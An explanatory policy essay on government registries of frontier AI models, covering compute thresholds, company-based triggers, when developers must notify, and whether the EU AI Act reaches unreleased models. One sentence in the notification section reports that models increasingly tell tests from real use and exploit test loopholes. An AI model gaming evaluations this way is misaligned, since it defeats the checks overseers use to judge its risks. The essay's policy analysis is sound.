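# Model registries and pre-release disclosure: how governments can learn which AI models exist and act on them in an emergency

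## What a model registry is and what governments can see without one

A model registry is a government's record of which AI models exist, who holds them and what they can do. Software engineers also use the term for something different, the private databases in which they compare their own training runs (Convergence Analysis, 2024). Other risky goods have had registers for years. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) compares model registries with those for chemicals and dangerous pathogens. In the European Union, suppliers must register every chemical substance they make or import above one tonne a year. In the United States, laboratories must tell a federal program which dangerous pathogens they handle and who has access to them, and then submit to inspections.

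The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. To train one, a developer uses computers to process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP, is the training compute, which is used in several laws to determine which models are covered. Training produces a set of files containing the weights, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without announcing it publicly.

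### From a list to an emergency order

Governments can combine a model registry with stronger measures. A disclosure duty requires a developer to give the government specified information about a model. This is called pre-release disclosure when the information is due before the public or customers can use the model. In pre-release testing, a government body or an outside evaluator examines the unreleased model itself. An emergency order is a binding instruction to restrict, slow, suspend or shut down a model immediately.

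It is easiest to see how these hang together by starting at the far end. An official who wants a model shut down tonight has to know which model, which company, and whether copies are running elsewhere. She also needs grounds that will survive a challenge, and for a model that nobody outside the company has used, independent grounds come mostly from tests. Testers in turn need to know what the developer built, how to run it and what its own staff have already found, which is what a disclosure contains. And a missing disclosure only stands out if somebody has an entry for the model with a blank beside it. (The entry itself starts from a very small disclosure, the bare notice that the model exists, so in practice the registry and the duty arrive together.)

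Testers can examine models without a registry if companies invite them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this through voluntary agreements with developers (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). But under such agreements, testers can examine only the models that a company chooses to tell them about.

### One model from plan to retirement

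How much a government misses without a registry depends on what stage the model has reached. A model begins as a planned training run, with a budget, reserved chips and chosen data. Outsiders may notice new data centers, large chip orders or remarks to investors, and can infer from these what a company could train. Only people inside the company know the size, purpose and start date of the actual run.

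Training follows and often takes months. From outside, a data center training a new model can look much like one serving customers with an old model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reported that overall performance had tended to improve smoothly with more compute, data and parameters, while particular skills sometimes appeared suddenly, though researchers dispute how to interpret this pattern. So a company can declare the size of a training run beforehand, but it can't say with confidence what the finished model will be able to do.

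The public may not hear about a model when its developer finishes training it. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher in December 2021, but Anderljung and colleagues point out that the model's own documentation suggests the company had developed it by December 2020. For about a year, the outside world didn't know about a model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. This is one old case and is weak evidence of typical delays now, but it shows that a model can exist long before its developer announces it. The gap matters because thieves can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist.

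During the same period, the company may use the unreleased model internally, for example to write code or do research. Anderljung and colleagues observed that developers often use models internally, and test them with paid crowdworkers, before any wide release, and that some models may never be sold because the company sells what they produce. An outsider might see a firm's products improve faster without being able to tell why. The developer has logs of which staff and automated systems use the model, for what tasks and with what permissions. As late as August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for US federal visibility into internally deployed frontier models.

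A developer may next share a model with selected partners. By May 2026 Anthropic had held its model Mythos back from public release because of its skill at finding security flaws, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026). The model's existence was public, and chosen technology and cybersecurity companies could use it, but regulators did not automatically get access. The European Union had an AI law and an AI Office, and the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times, yet European authorities had very little insight into the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Only Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it directly. The institute got no pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, which went to approved partners on September 1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold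 new AI models*. The institute's director wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the US had access.

Public release changes what outsiders can learn about a model more than any other step. Thousands of people start probing the model, and they find things the developer missed. Years after GPT-3 came out, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. But outsiders who reach a model only through the company's interface still can't verify what filters or late training shape the answers, whether the company has changed the model since the last test, or which of several models handled a given question (Hadfield 2026, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*). If the weights get out, outsiders can study the model far more closely, and the developer loses track of who has it. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers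 in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

When a company retires a model, customers see the service disappear, but they can't tell whether the company deleted the weights, archived them or kept running them internally. Others may also have built on the model before then. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca by further training LLaMA on sample outputs from an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Alpaca is a derivative model, one made from another by further training, compression or copying of outputs. The researchers soon took it offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code and instructions for rebuilding it stayed on the web. A registry would therefore have to define "retired" more exactly than "no longer on offer".

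For most of a model's life, a government without a registry depends on what the company chooses to tell it. Little independent evidence is available before public release, but the model can be stolen or put to serious use once its weights are finished.

### The first proposals, 2023 and 2024

The call for a registry dates from the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In July 2023, a legal scholar, a former California Supreme Court justice and a technology publisher argued for one in a short commentary, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023). They complained that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about large AI models, and that even the companies could only guess at what their rivals had.

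Under their scheme, a national office would register models near and slightly above the level of GPT-4. Developers would have to describe, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but the weights and the data would stay with the company. False or inadequate filings would bring penalties, including removal from the register. Deploying an unregistered model or using its services would be illegal, so customers would also have reason to ask for proof of registration.

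Hadfield, returning to the proposal in 2026, compares that last rule to an employer's duty to check that a new hire may legally work in the country. Buyers would do much of the enforcement, and foreign developers would have to register to sell in the country. The state could also suspend a model's registration, and lawful customers would then have to stop using it. She concedes that this would probably require new technical infrastructure, perhaps a check of the model's registration status at every call. A model that a company uses only in-house has no buyers, so nobody outside the company can check it.

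Hadfield and colleagues also expected registration to separate scrupulous developers from the rest, since evading such an easy rule would invite closer scrutiny. This benefit is limited because authorities can identify an evader from a missing entry only if they have some other way of learning that the model exists.

Anderljung and colleagues published a paper in the same month. Some of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They made registration and reporting one of three building blocks for regulating frontier models, alongside a process for setting safety standards and a means of making companies comply with them. They wanted early visibility because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a widely used model can fail, and models can spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. Some of this can happen before release, so they wanted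 regulation to cover development as well. For the highest-risk activities, and only if other approaches looked inadequate, they also considered requiring licenses to deploy a model and perhaps even to develop one.

McKernon and colleagues turned the idea into a design in September 2024. They gave a registry four purposes:

- to let governments monitor what frontier models can do and what risks they carry
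- to let enforcers pinpoint the models to which a rule applies
- to give lawmakers a basis for new rules aimed at particular kinds of model
- to build up expertise in the public service, which would have to read and question the filings

Developers would register before public deployment and review each entry twice a year, and those who failed to comply would pay a fine set as a percentage of turnover. McKernon and colleagues left out licensing and mandatory safety standards because they considered methods for testing AI safety too immature to enforce. They deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. They also say it could later make licensing, tiered access controls and mandatory off-switches possible. These statements don't contradict each other, but a developer deciding whether to support a registry will consider both carefully.

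These proposals agree on much, partly because Hadfield is an author of all three, so they are better read as one line of thought developed over fourteen months than as three separate endorsements. They differ on how early governments should look at a model, which has since become the most pressing question. The 2024 design has companies register models before public deployment, which would leave a model used only internally unregistered. Anderljung and colleagues had already argued for looking earlier. The US federal government has adopted neither version. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators and, as the Hoover Institution notes, rules out reading the framework as mandatory licensing or preclearance.

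### Whether a list stops any harm

The main objection to a model registry is that it is just paperwork, which makes no model safer but may let a government feel that it has acted. This worry is based on real experience with a different kind of register, the public websites on which governments list the algorithms they use themselves.

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020. A year later the two registers held eight entries in total, mostly on uncontroversial municipal services and none on welfare or law enforcement. *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) called the enthusiasm for such registers "ethics theater". Later research, reviewed in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of Dutch entries included an assessment of fundamental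 rights. Canada published a much fuller register, covering 409 systems, in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all of them, found that the entries described the technology but obscured the human judgment and training needed to run it, and warned of a "performative compliance exercise".

The experience of the city registers applies only partly to frontier models. Those registers were voluntary and addressed the general public, who could do little with what they read. A confidential registry would be read by a government office with staff and legal powers, if the legislature provides them. But a company with an unreleased model can also be expected to leave out sensitive cases and to describe itself without anyone checking. Registration did have one benefit that didn't depend on readers, which was that filling in an entry pushed Dutch civil servants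 to ask whether the system was justified and what its legal basis was. Hadfield hopes for a similar effect inside AI companies.

Defenders reply that every stronger power depends on having a list of models. Inspectors can't examine a model, and courts can't enjoin it, unless they know it exists. Anderljung and colleagues make the general point that all administrative enforcement depends on adequate information. McKernon and colleagues apply it to the extreme case, in which a government orders a pause in development and must then find models whose developers haven't complied. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) offers some support, though it is more skeptical. It examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing and found none of them a "magic remedy", but it held that regulation was almost certain to miss its target without good information about harms and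 risks. Cuéllar co-wrote both this paper and the original registry proposal.

The reply correctly shows that a government needs something like a registry before it can compel anything about an unreleased model. Its defenders sometimes want it to prove more, but it doesn't show that a registry will lead to the power to compel, or that officials would use that power well. Hatheway's complaint about the White House plan of May 2026, that review "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight, would apply equally to a registry that nobody checks and that comes with no powers.

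A registry's usefulness depends on its details, which have to be settled in a rough order. A legislature first decides which models and companies must be declared, usually by setting a threshold of training compute or company size, and then which event triggers the duty to notify. Internal use needs separate rules, because no customer or outside user will report it. The next decisions are what the record contains, who may read it, on what terms government testers get access before release, and how to verify companies' declarations and find omissions. Only then can officials work out what they must have on file before they order a shutdown. The incidents of 2026 made that a practical question.

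## Deciding which models and companies must be declared

A duty to declare models needs a rule that a company can apply to itself, because no official has seen the model yet. Lawmakers usually choose a quantity and set a threshold for it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, group the candidates into facts about the company, such as its revenue; the money or compute used to build the model; the model's measured abilities; and its reach among users. For each one they ask how early the developer knows the figure, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider could check it. The outside check matters because a company that alone decides whether a law covers it may exempt itself. They warn that this can leave a policy with little effect, and cite an earlier New York rule on AI as an example.

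Counting users is no help here, since an unreleased model hasn't got any. Governments began with compute.

### The first American reporting rule

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The threshold for models of DNA or RNA was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, according to Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. A small, specialized model can be dangerous in biology even if it isn't good at much else.

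In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers report every quarter on the qualifying work they had done and the work they planned for the next six months, including training runs not yet begun. McKernon and colleagues objected that quarterly reports would keep constant administrative pressure on companies and add little safety information that less frequent updates would miss. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule, and the government dropped the plan.

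The order's main threshold may never have mattered much in practice. In the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to have crossed 10^26 FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, released a month after the order was revoked. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same threshold, and Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes it as the first American legislation with a minimum compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" and requires the developer to notify the European Commission.

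### Working out the number

Training compute became the usual measure because developers have to reserve chips before training starts, so they can estimate the total in advance. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, judged compute the most suitable measure then available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny.

The standard estimate for a language model is short:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

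Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

For a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) trained on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13), the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold of 10^25. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 and the model crosses the EU threshold. It is still far below California's threshold of 10^26. Tripling both the parameters and the tokens would multiply the original 9 × 10^24 by nine, to 8.1 × 10^25, which is also below California's threshold.

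A developer can also calculate the number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At half their peak speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about three weeks for the 9 × 10^24 operations in the example. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method as long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 may therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25.

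Deciding which compute to include is harder than the multiplication. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 practice answers and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety testing, exploratory research and generating synthetic data that anyone can download. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists further cases that a statute would have to settle, such as a training run that crashes and restarts from an earlier point, or a model that keeps learning after release. US states might settle these cases differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

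Small developers can apply a compute threshold with little effort, and most can see at once that they are exempt. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI infers from this that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Few university laboratories have that much money. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds for this reason, as the best available tool for limiting the burden of regulation.

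### How long the list would be

Around mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that it couldn't rule out. It rated only nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision. Where companies withheld the details, Epoch often inferred compute from a model's test scores. When it checked this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Outsiders can therefore estimate roughly how many models exceed a compute threshold but often can't tell which ones, which is a fair argument for making developers declare them.

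Far fewer models had crossed the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates of only a few. Epoch AI had forecast about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with scenarios for 2030 ranging from 61 to 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives 90% intervals of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP for the end of 2028.

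Both forecasts are probably low for a registry's purposes. Epoch counts only notable models that the public knows about, which leaves out unreleased models, and it counts a model and its further-trained variants as one. An office could still handle a few hundred entries. Canada's register of its own government's algorithms already had 409. But under a fixed threshold, more and more of the entries would describe models well behind the best, and staff would spend their time on those.

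Raising the threshold is easier in the EU, where the Commission can amend it itself, than in California, where any change needs a new law. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the state's legislators removed a power for the attorney general to adjust who counts as a covered developer and replaced it with a yearly report with recommendations to the legislature.

### Where compute misleads

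Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that bigger training runs make more capable models. They worked tolerably well while almost all compute went into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could then track the scarce chips and energy and roughly predict what the next model could do.

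This changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1 did much better than other frontier models in mathematics and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many of them. Within months the next small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Epoch AI thinks these mini models probably fell below even the EU threshold.

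Training compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, partly because of post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining. Ball and Ramakrishnan put post-training at 10 to 20% of a model's training compute in 2025 and expected the share to rise. The EU and California both count it, but an operation used for reinforcement learning can add more ability than one used for pretraining, so the total can understate what the developer has gained. The total also leaves out compute used when answering, even though the same weights perform better on many tasks when the company lets them run longer on each question.

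Distillation opens a wider gap. Here a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the Commission lets it ignore the compute that went into training the large one. A student model with 20 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the EU line, however powerful its teacher was. (Running the teacher to produce private training data does count, but producing a token takes only about a third of the compute that training the same model on it would.)

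Developers would look for such savings even without a law, since compute is one of their main costs, as Ball had already pointed out in Hyperdimensional. Even OpenAI's flagship models haven't grown steadily. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch estimated that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than its predecessor.

These cases prove that a compute threshold misses some capable models, but not that it misses many of the very best. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expected the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold set in 2025. A threshold is more likely to miss small, efficient models a step behind the frontier. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should never be used alone and works best as an easily applied first filter, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reaches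 much the same conclusion. A rough filter is less of a problem for a registry than for a licensing scheme, because a developer included by mistake only has to fill in a form.

### Money and measured ability

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, added a cost test to its compute threshold, covering only models whose training compute cost at least $100 million. Compute gets cheaper every year, and critics had pointed out that ordinary companies would eventually be able to afford 10^26 FLOP. A dollar threshold adjusts automatically as prices fall, but the same training run can cost different amounts depending on whether a company rents or owns its chips. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, from the venture capital firm a16z, adds that several companies increasingly train one model in turn, so no single company pays the full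 cost.

SB 53 uses a revenue test instead. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding year. Legislators first set the figure at $100 million, to spare smaller startups, and later raised it. Revenue is easy to audit, and of these tests it burdens small firms least. It also reveals the least about unreleased models, since a well-funded laboratory can train a very large model before it has sold anything. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also cites critics who worry about a "regulatory cliff."

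Officials care about capability, and the EU law defines a high-risk model as one whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Crossing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model qualifies. The developer can rebut it with evidence such as benchmark results, but bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. In the United States, the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI write a capability-based definition that changes as the technology does. The US government also has a classified capability benchmark for use in testing.

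Developers can't run the decisive tests for dangerous abilities until training is well along, and experts disagree about which results should cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a developer whose duties begin when it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look. A small company would also have to pay for testing just to learn whether the rule applied to it. As a substitute for such tests, McKernon and colleagues proposed a much lower compute threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models that are trained mainly on data from fields such as chemical weapons, biology or hacking, or that have been shown to make dangerous work in those fields easier.

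### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use the company, rather than the model, as the trigger for duties. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though the figure is only illustrative. They compare AI with finance, where supervisors watch the bank itself because its products can suddenly become dangerous if its controls fail. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve one product at a time because a drug seldom becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

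Some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might run a highly capable agent alongside a weaker model that contains dangerous biological knowledge, and together they could do what neither could alone. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might each fall below a compute threshold.

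A company trigger also avoids arguments about when a model is new. The developer would report at regular intervals on major new abilities in anything it was training, storing or using, and would report big decisions between those reports. This suits unreleased models because the developer already has a duty to report before a model exists.

Bommasani and colleagues make the case against company-level thresholds in the California Report, published a few weeks earlier. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a hugely influential model. They add that a threshold based on size may capture big companies from other industries that are only trying out AI. This second objection applies to thresholds based on headcount or total revenue, but much less to one based on AI research spending. The first is harder to answer, and Ball and Ramakrishnan partly concede it.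 They say company-based rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for those developers. They are less worried about a company splitting itself up to stay under the threshold, because banking and labor law already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and a split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier.

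A company trigger determines only who must report to a registry. An official who has to restrict a model needs to know which one, so companies would still have to identify each model in their filings.

Several schemes now combine tests, and how many models and companies they cover depends largely on whether all the conditions must be met or only one. SB 53 imposes most of its duties only when both the model and the company are large, which keeps the list very short. McKernon and colleagues would register a model that met any one of four conditions. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, the basis for its draft federal bill, combines both approaches, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

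| Scheme | Model test | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Over 10^26 FLOP; over 10^23 for models of biological sequences | None |
| California SB 53 (most duties) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue, with affiliates |
| McKernon and colleagues | Any of: 10^26 FLOP; 10^14 training tokens; 10^12 active parameters; 10^23 FLOP plus a high-risk field | None |
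| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | Over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Anthropic's framework | "Very large" models | Over $500 million a year from AI, or over $1 billion a year on AI research |

Nearly all of these rules would cover the largest companies, but they differ on a rich startup that has trained a model using 10^26 operations and sold nothing. Most of SB 53's duties would not apply to it until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover it if it spent enough on research, and Anthropic's probably would too. The compute-only thresholds would cover it immediately. Requiring a minimum revenue is therefore a poor way to find unreleased models, though revenue is a reasonable way to decide who should face the heavier duties. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists which companies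 to cover among the choices California still has to make.

### What counts as one model

A company that knows it must declare a model must also decide what counts as one model. Training produces a series of saved copies, called checkpoints. The developer may fine-tune a copy (train it further for some purpose), compress it, merge its weights with another model's, or run the same weights behind different safeguards. OpenAI first published GPT-3 as a family of eight models. McKernon and colleagues counted at least fifty that could be called GPT-3 by 2024.

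The European Commission defines a model broadly. It counts the large pretraining run and everything the same developer later does with the result, including checkpoints, versions and fine-tunes, as one model. The developer has to keep adding the compute for this later work to the model's total, and if it merges models, it adds up the compute behind all of them. A developer therefore can't avoid declaring a model by splitting one big project into several small ones, but a single entry may contain models with quite different abilities.

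McKernon and colleagues propose letting developers register models as families, an idea borrowed from drug registration, where a manufacturer can list different doses of one medicine together. The developer would describe the family member that ranks highest on each measure, such as size or compute. A new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded the family's best by some margin, perhaps 20%, or arrived some years after the first registration. Otherwise the developer would just report its name.

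Neither approach handles safeguards well. Customers may get a version that refuses to help with hacking while the company's own staff use identical weights without the refusals, and both versions have the same parameters, tokens and compute. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for taking a model off its high-risk list, reasoning that the model still poses the risk. But an official reading the entry would also want to know which versions are running, what protections each one has and who can use it. This is a reason to have one entry per pretraining run, with a line under it for each version in use.

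Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, that company takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model already classed as high-risk. When a modification to a high-risk model exceeds the one-third limit, the modified model is high-risk too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional.

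The one-third test leaves a gap when two companies split the training. In the earlier example, the developer took its own model over the EU line by adding 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. If it had instead published the weights at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the line, and a second company had done the same reinforcement learning, neither would have had to notify anyone, because the modification would have used only 22% of the original compute. The resulting model could be identical. The Commission could still designate it, but only if it had heard of it.

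The Commission uses a proportion because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a large model than in a small one, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers unequally. It acknowledges that few modifications may reach a third at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. But the amount of compute used is a bad guide to what a modification does. The Stanford researchers made Alpaca for less than $600. A short fine-tune that removes a model's refusals could matter far more to a regulator than a long one that teaches it Finnish. The government will learn about the short one only if it asks modifiers what they changed as well as how much compute they used.

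## Deciding when a developer must notify the government

A developer that must declare a model also needs to know when to do so. A government can do more with an earlier notice, but less is known about the model at that point. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model at a steady 10^24 FLOP a day for 120 days, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The running total passes the EU threshold of 10^25 on day 10 and California's threshold of 10^26 on day 100. Staff start using the model for their own work on day 130, and the company releases it on day 220.

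### The possible triggers, in order

The earliest possible trigger is the plan for the training run. Before day 0, the developer knows how many chips it has reserved, where they are, how large the model will be and roughly what data will go in. It can also use smaller models to forecast the new model's test scores, but it can't say what the finished model will be able to do. At this stage a government could still influence almost everything, including how well the company will protect the weights. This trigger also brings the most false alarms, meaning notices about models that turn out not to matter, because companies cancel, shrink and merge training runs, and some models perform worse than expected.

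A threshold crossed during training is more certain, because the developer can read the total compute from its own logs. How much a government could still change depends on how high the threshold is. The developer still has 92% of the compute left to use when it crosses the lower threshold on day 10, but only 17% when it crosses the higher one on day 100. The lower threshold also brings more false alarms. The computers in the example pass 10^25 FLOP every ten days, so they could in principle produce 36 such models a year, most of them well behind the best. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months and reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it.

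The end of training is hard to use as a reporting deadline because developers keep improving a model through post-training. The European Commission counts that work as part of the same model, so in EU practice a model has no finishing date. A law could instead require notice when pretraining ends, on day 120. The government could then still affect who gets access to the model and whether the company releases it, but it would be too late to affect whether the model exists. There would be fewer false alarms, because developers would not report runs they had abandoned before that point.

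Requiring developers to notify the government of a dangerous test result would give officials the information they most want, with few false alarms, but it would miss some cases. Developers would have an incentive not to look, as Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out, and even one that looks hard may still find nothing. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the International AI Safety Report. The wording of the requirement also matters. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. A duty to report whenever a company can't rule out a dangerous ability would have applied to these companies, but a duty to report only abilities they had found might not have applied to any of them.

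By the first internal use, on day 130, the developer has a working model and some test results, and has decided which staff and automated systems may use the model. A government could still press for tighter permissions, better security or a later release. The number of false alarms depends on how "internal use" is defined, since developers constantly run unfinished copies to check how training is going.

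If the company notifies the government at release, on day 220, it knows more than at any earlier point, and there are almost no false alarms. But if it publishes the weights, nobody can get them back. If it sells access through its own servers, it can still withdraw the model, though customers may by then depend on it. The summary of the registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed gives no minimum interval between registration and deployment, so a developer could apparently register a model on day 219 and release it the next day.

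### The two-week notice in the EU

The EU has one of the earliest triggers. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" once its model meets the legal condition, or once it becomes known that the model will meet it. In practice, the condition is the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The quoted wording is from the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which uses the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, including that month's amendments.

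The words "becomes known" make the deadline months earlier. The European Commission asks developers to estimate their total compute before the large pretraining run begins. The two weeks start if the estimate is above the threshold; otherwise, the developer must keep tracking its actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's life. The Commission's working paper did not cover notification in detail, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), but the final guidelines make clear that notice may be due before training ends.

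The Commission's test is whether the developer can reasonably foresee that a model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold, so the developer can't wait until it is certain. In the earlier example, a developer planned a model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then added 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Its two weeks to notify would start when it decided on the extra training, even if the total didn't pass 10^25 FLOP until weeks later.

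The notice can be very short. The Commission asks in particular for the amount of compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer estimated it. For the model in this section, the developer would submit the figure 1.2 × 10^26 and perhaps a page of arithmetic.

A developer that argues against the high-risk label in its notification has to supply more information. Its benchmark results can be forecasts, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, training techniques and the tools it will use. The Commission then judges whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. The extra duties continue while the Commission decides. They end if it accepts the arguments, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially.

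Because of those duties, a developer whose model is wrongly classified as high-risk bears a greater burden in Europe than it would under a registry that only lists models. A company with a high-risk model has to assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. It therefore has a motive, which a simple registry wouldn't create, to contest the classification or estimate its compute on the low side.

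If a company fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the company, but only after it becomes aware of the model. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. However, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document showing that the Commission had given low priority to the rules setting out the criteria for designation.

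### Models that never reach the European market

Several passages bear on whether the EU rule covers a model that a company keeps for itself, and they are not fully consistent. The Act places its duties on "providers", and a company becomes a provider by developing a model and placing it on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. The amendments of July 2026 kept this exclusion, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. On their own, these provisions leave an unreleased model outside the law.

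The Commission, however, counts more than sales as placing a model on the market. Its examples include providing access through an interface or a chatbot, but also using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that screens every message sent to a European chatbot would plausibly count, but it is doubtful whether a model that only helped write the chatbot's code would.

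*Recital 97*, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, supports both a narrow and a broad reading of which models the Act covers. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a service and don't affect anyone's rights. It then says that high-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The next sentence excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

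The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, offers a partial solution. It also treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for internal processes doesn't apply to high-risk models. Since the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use in the Union, a developer might be covered if its engineers in Dublin work with an unreleased high-risk model every day, but probably not if they do that work only in San Francisco.

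So the best reading is that the Act doesn't cover a model that never reaches the EU market in any of these ways, however powerful it is. The guidelines and the answers aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

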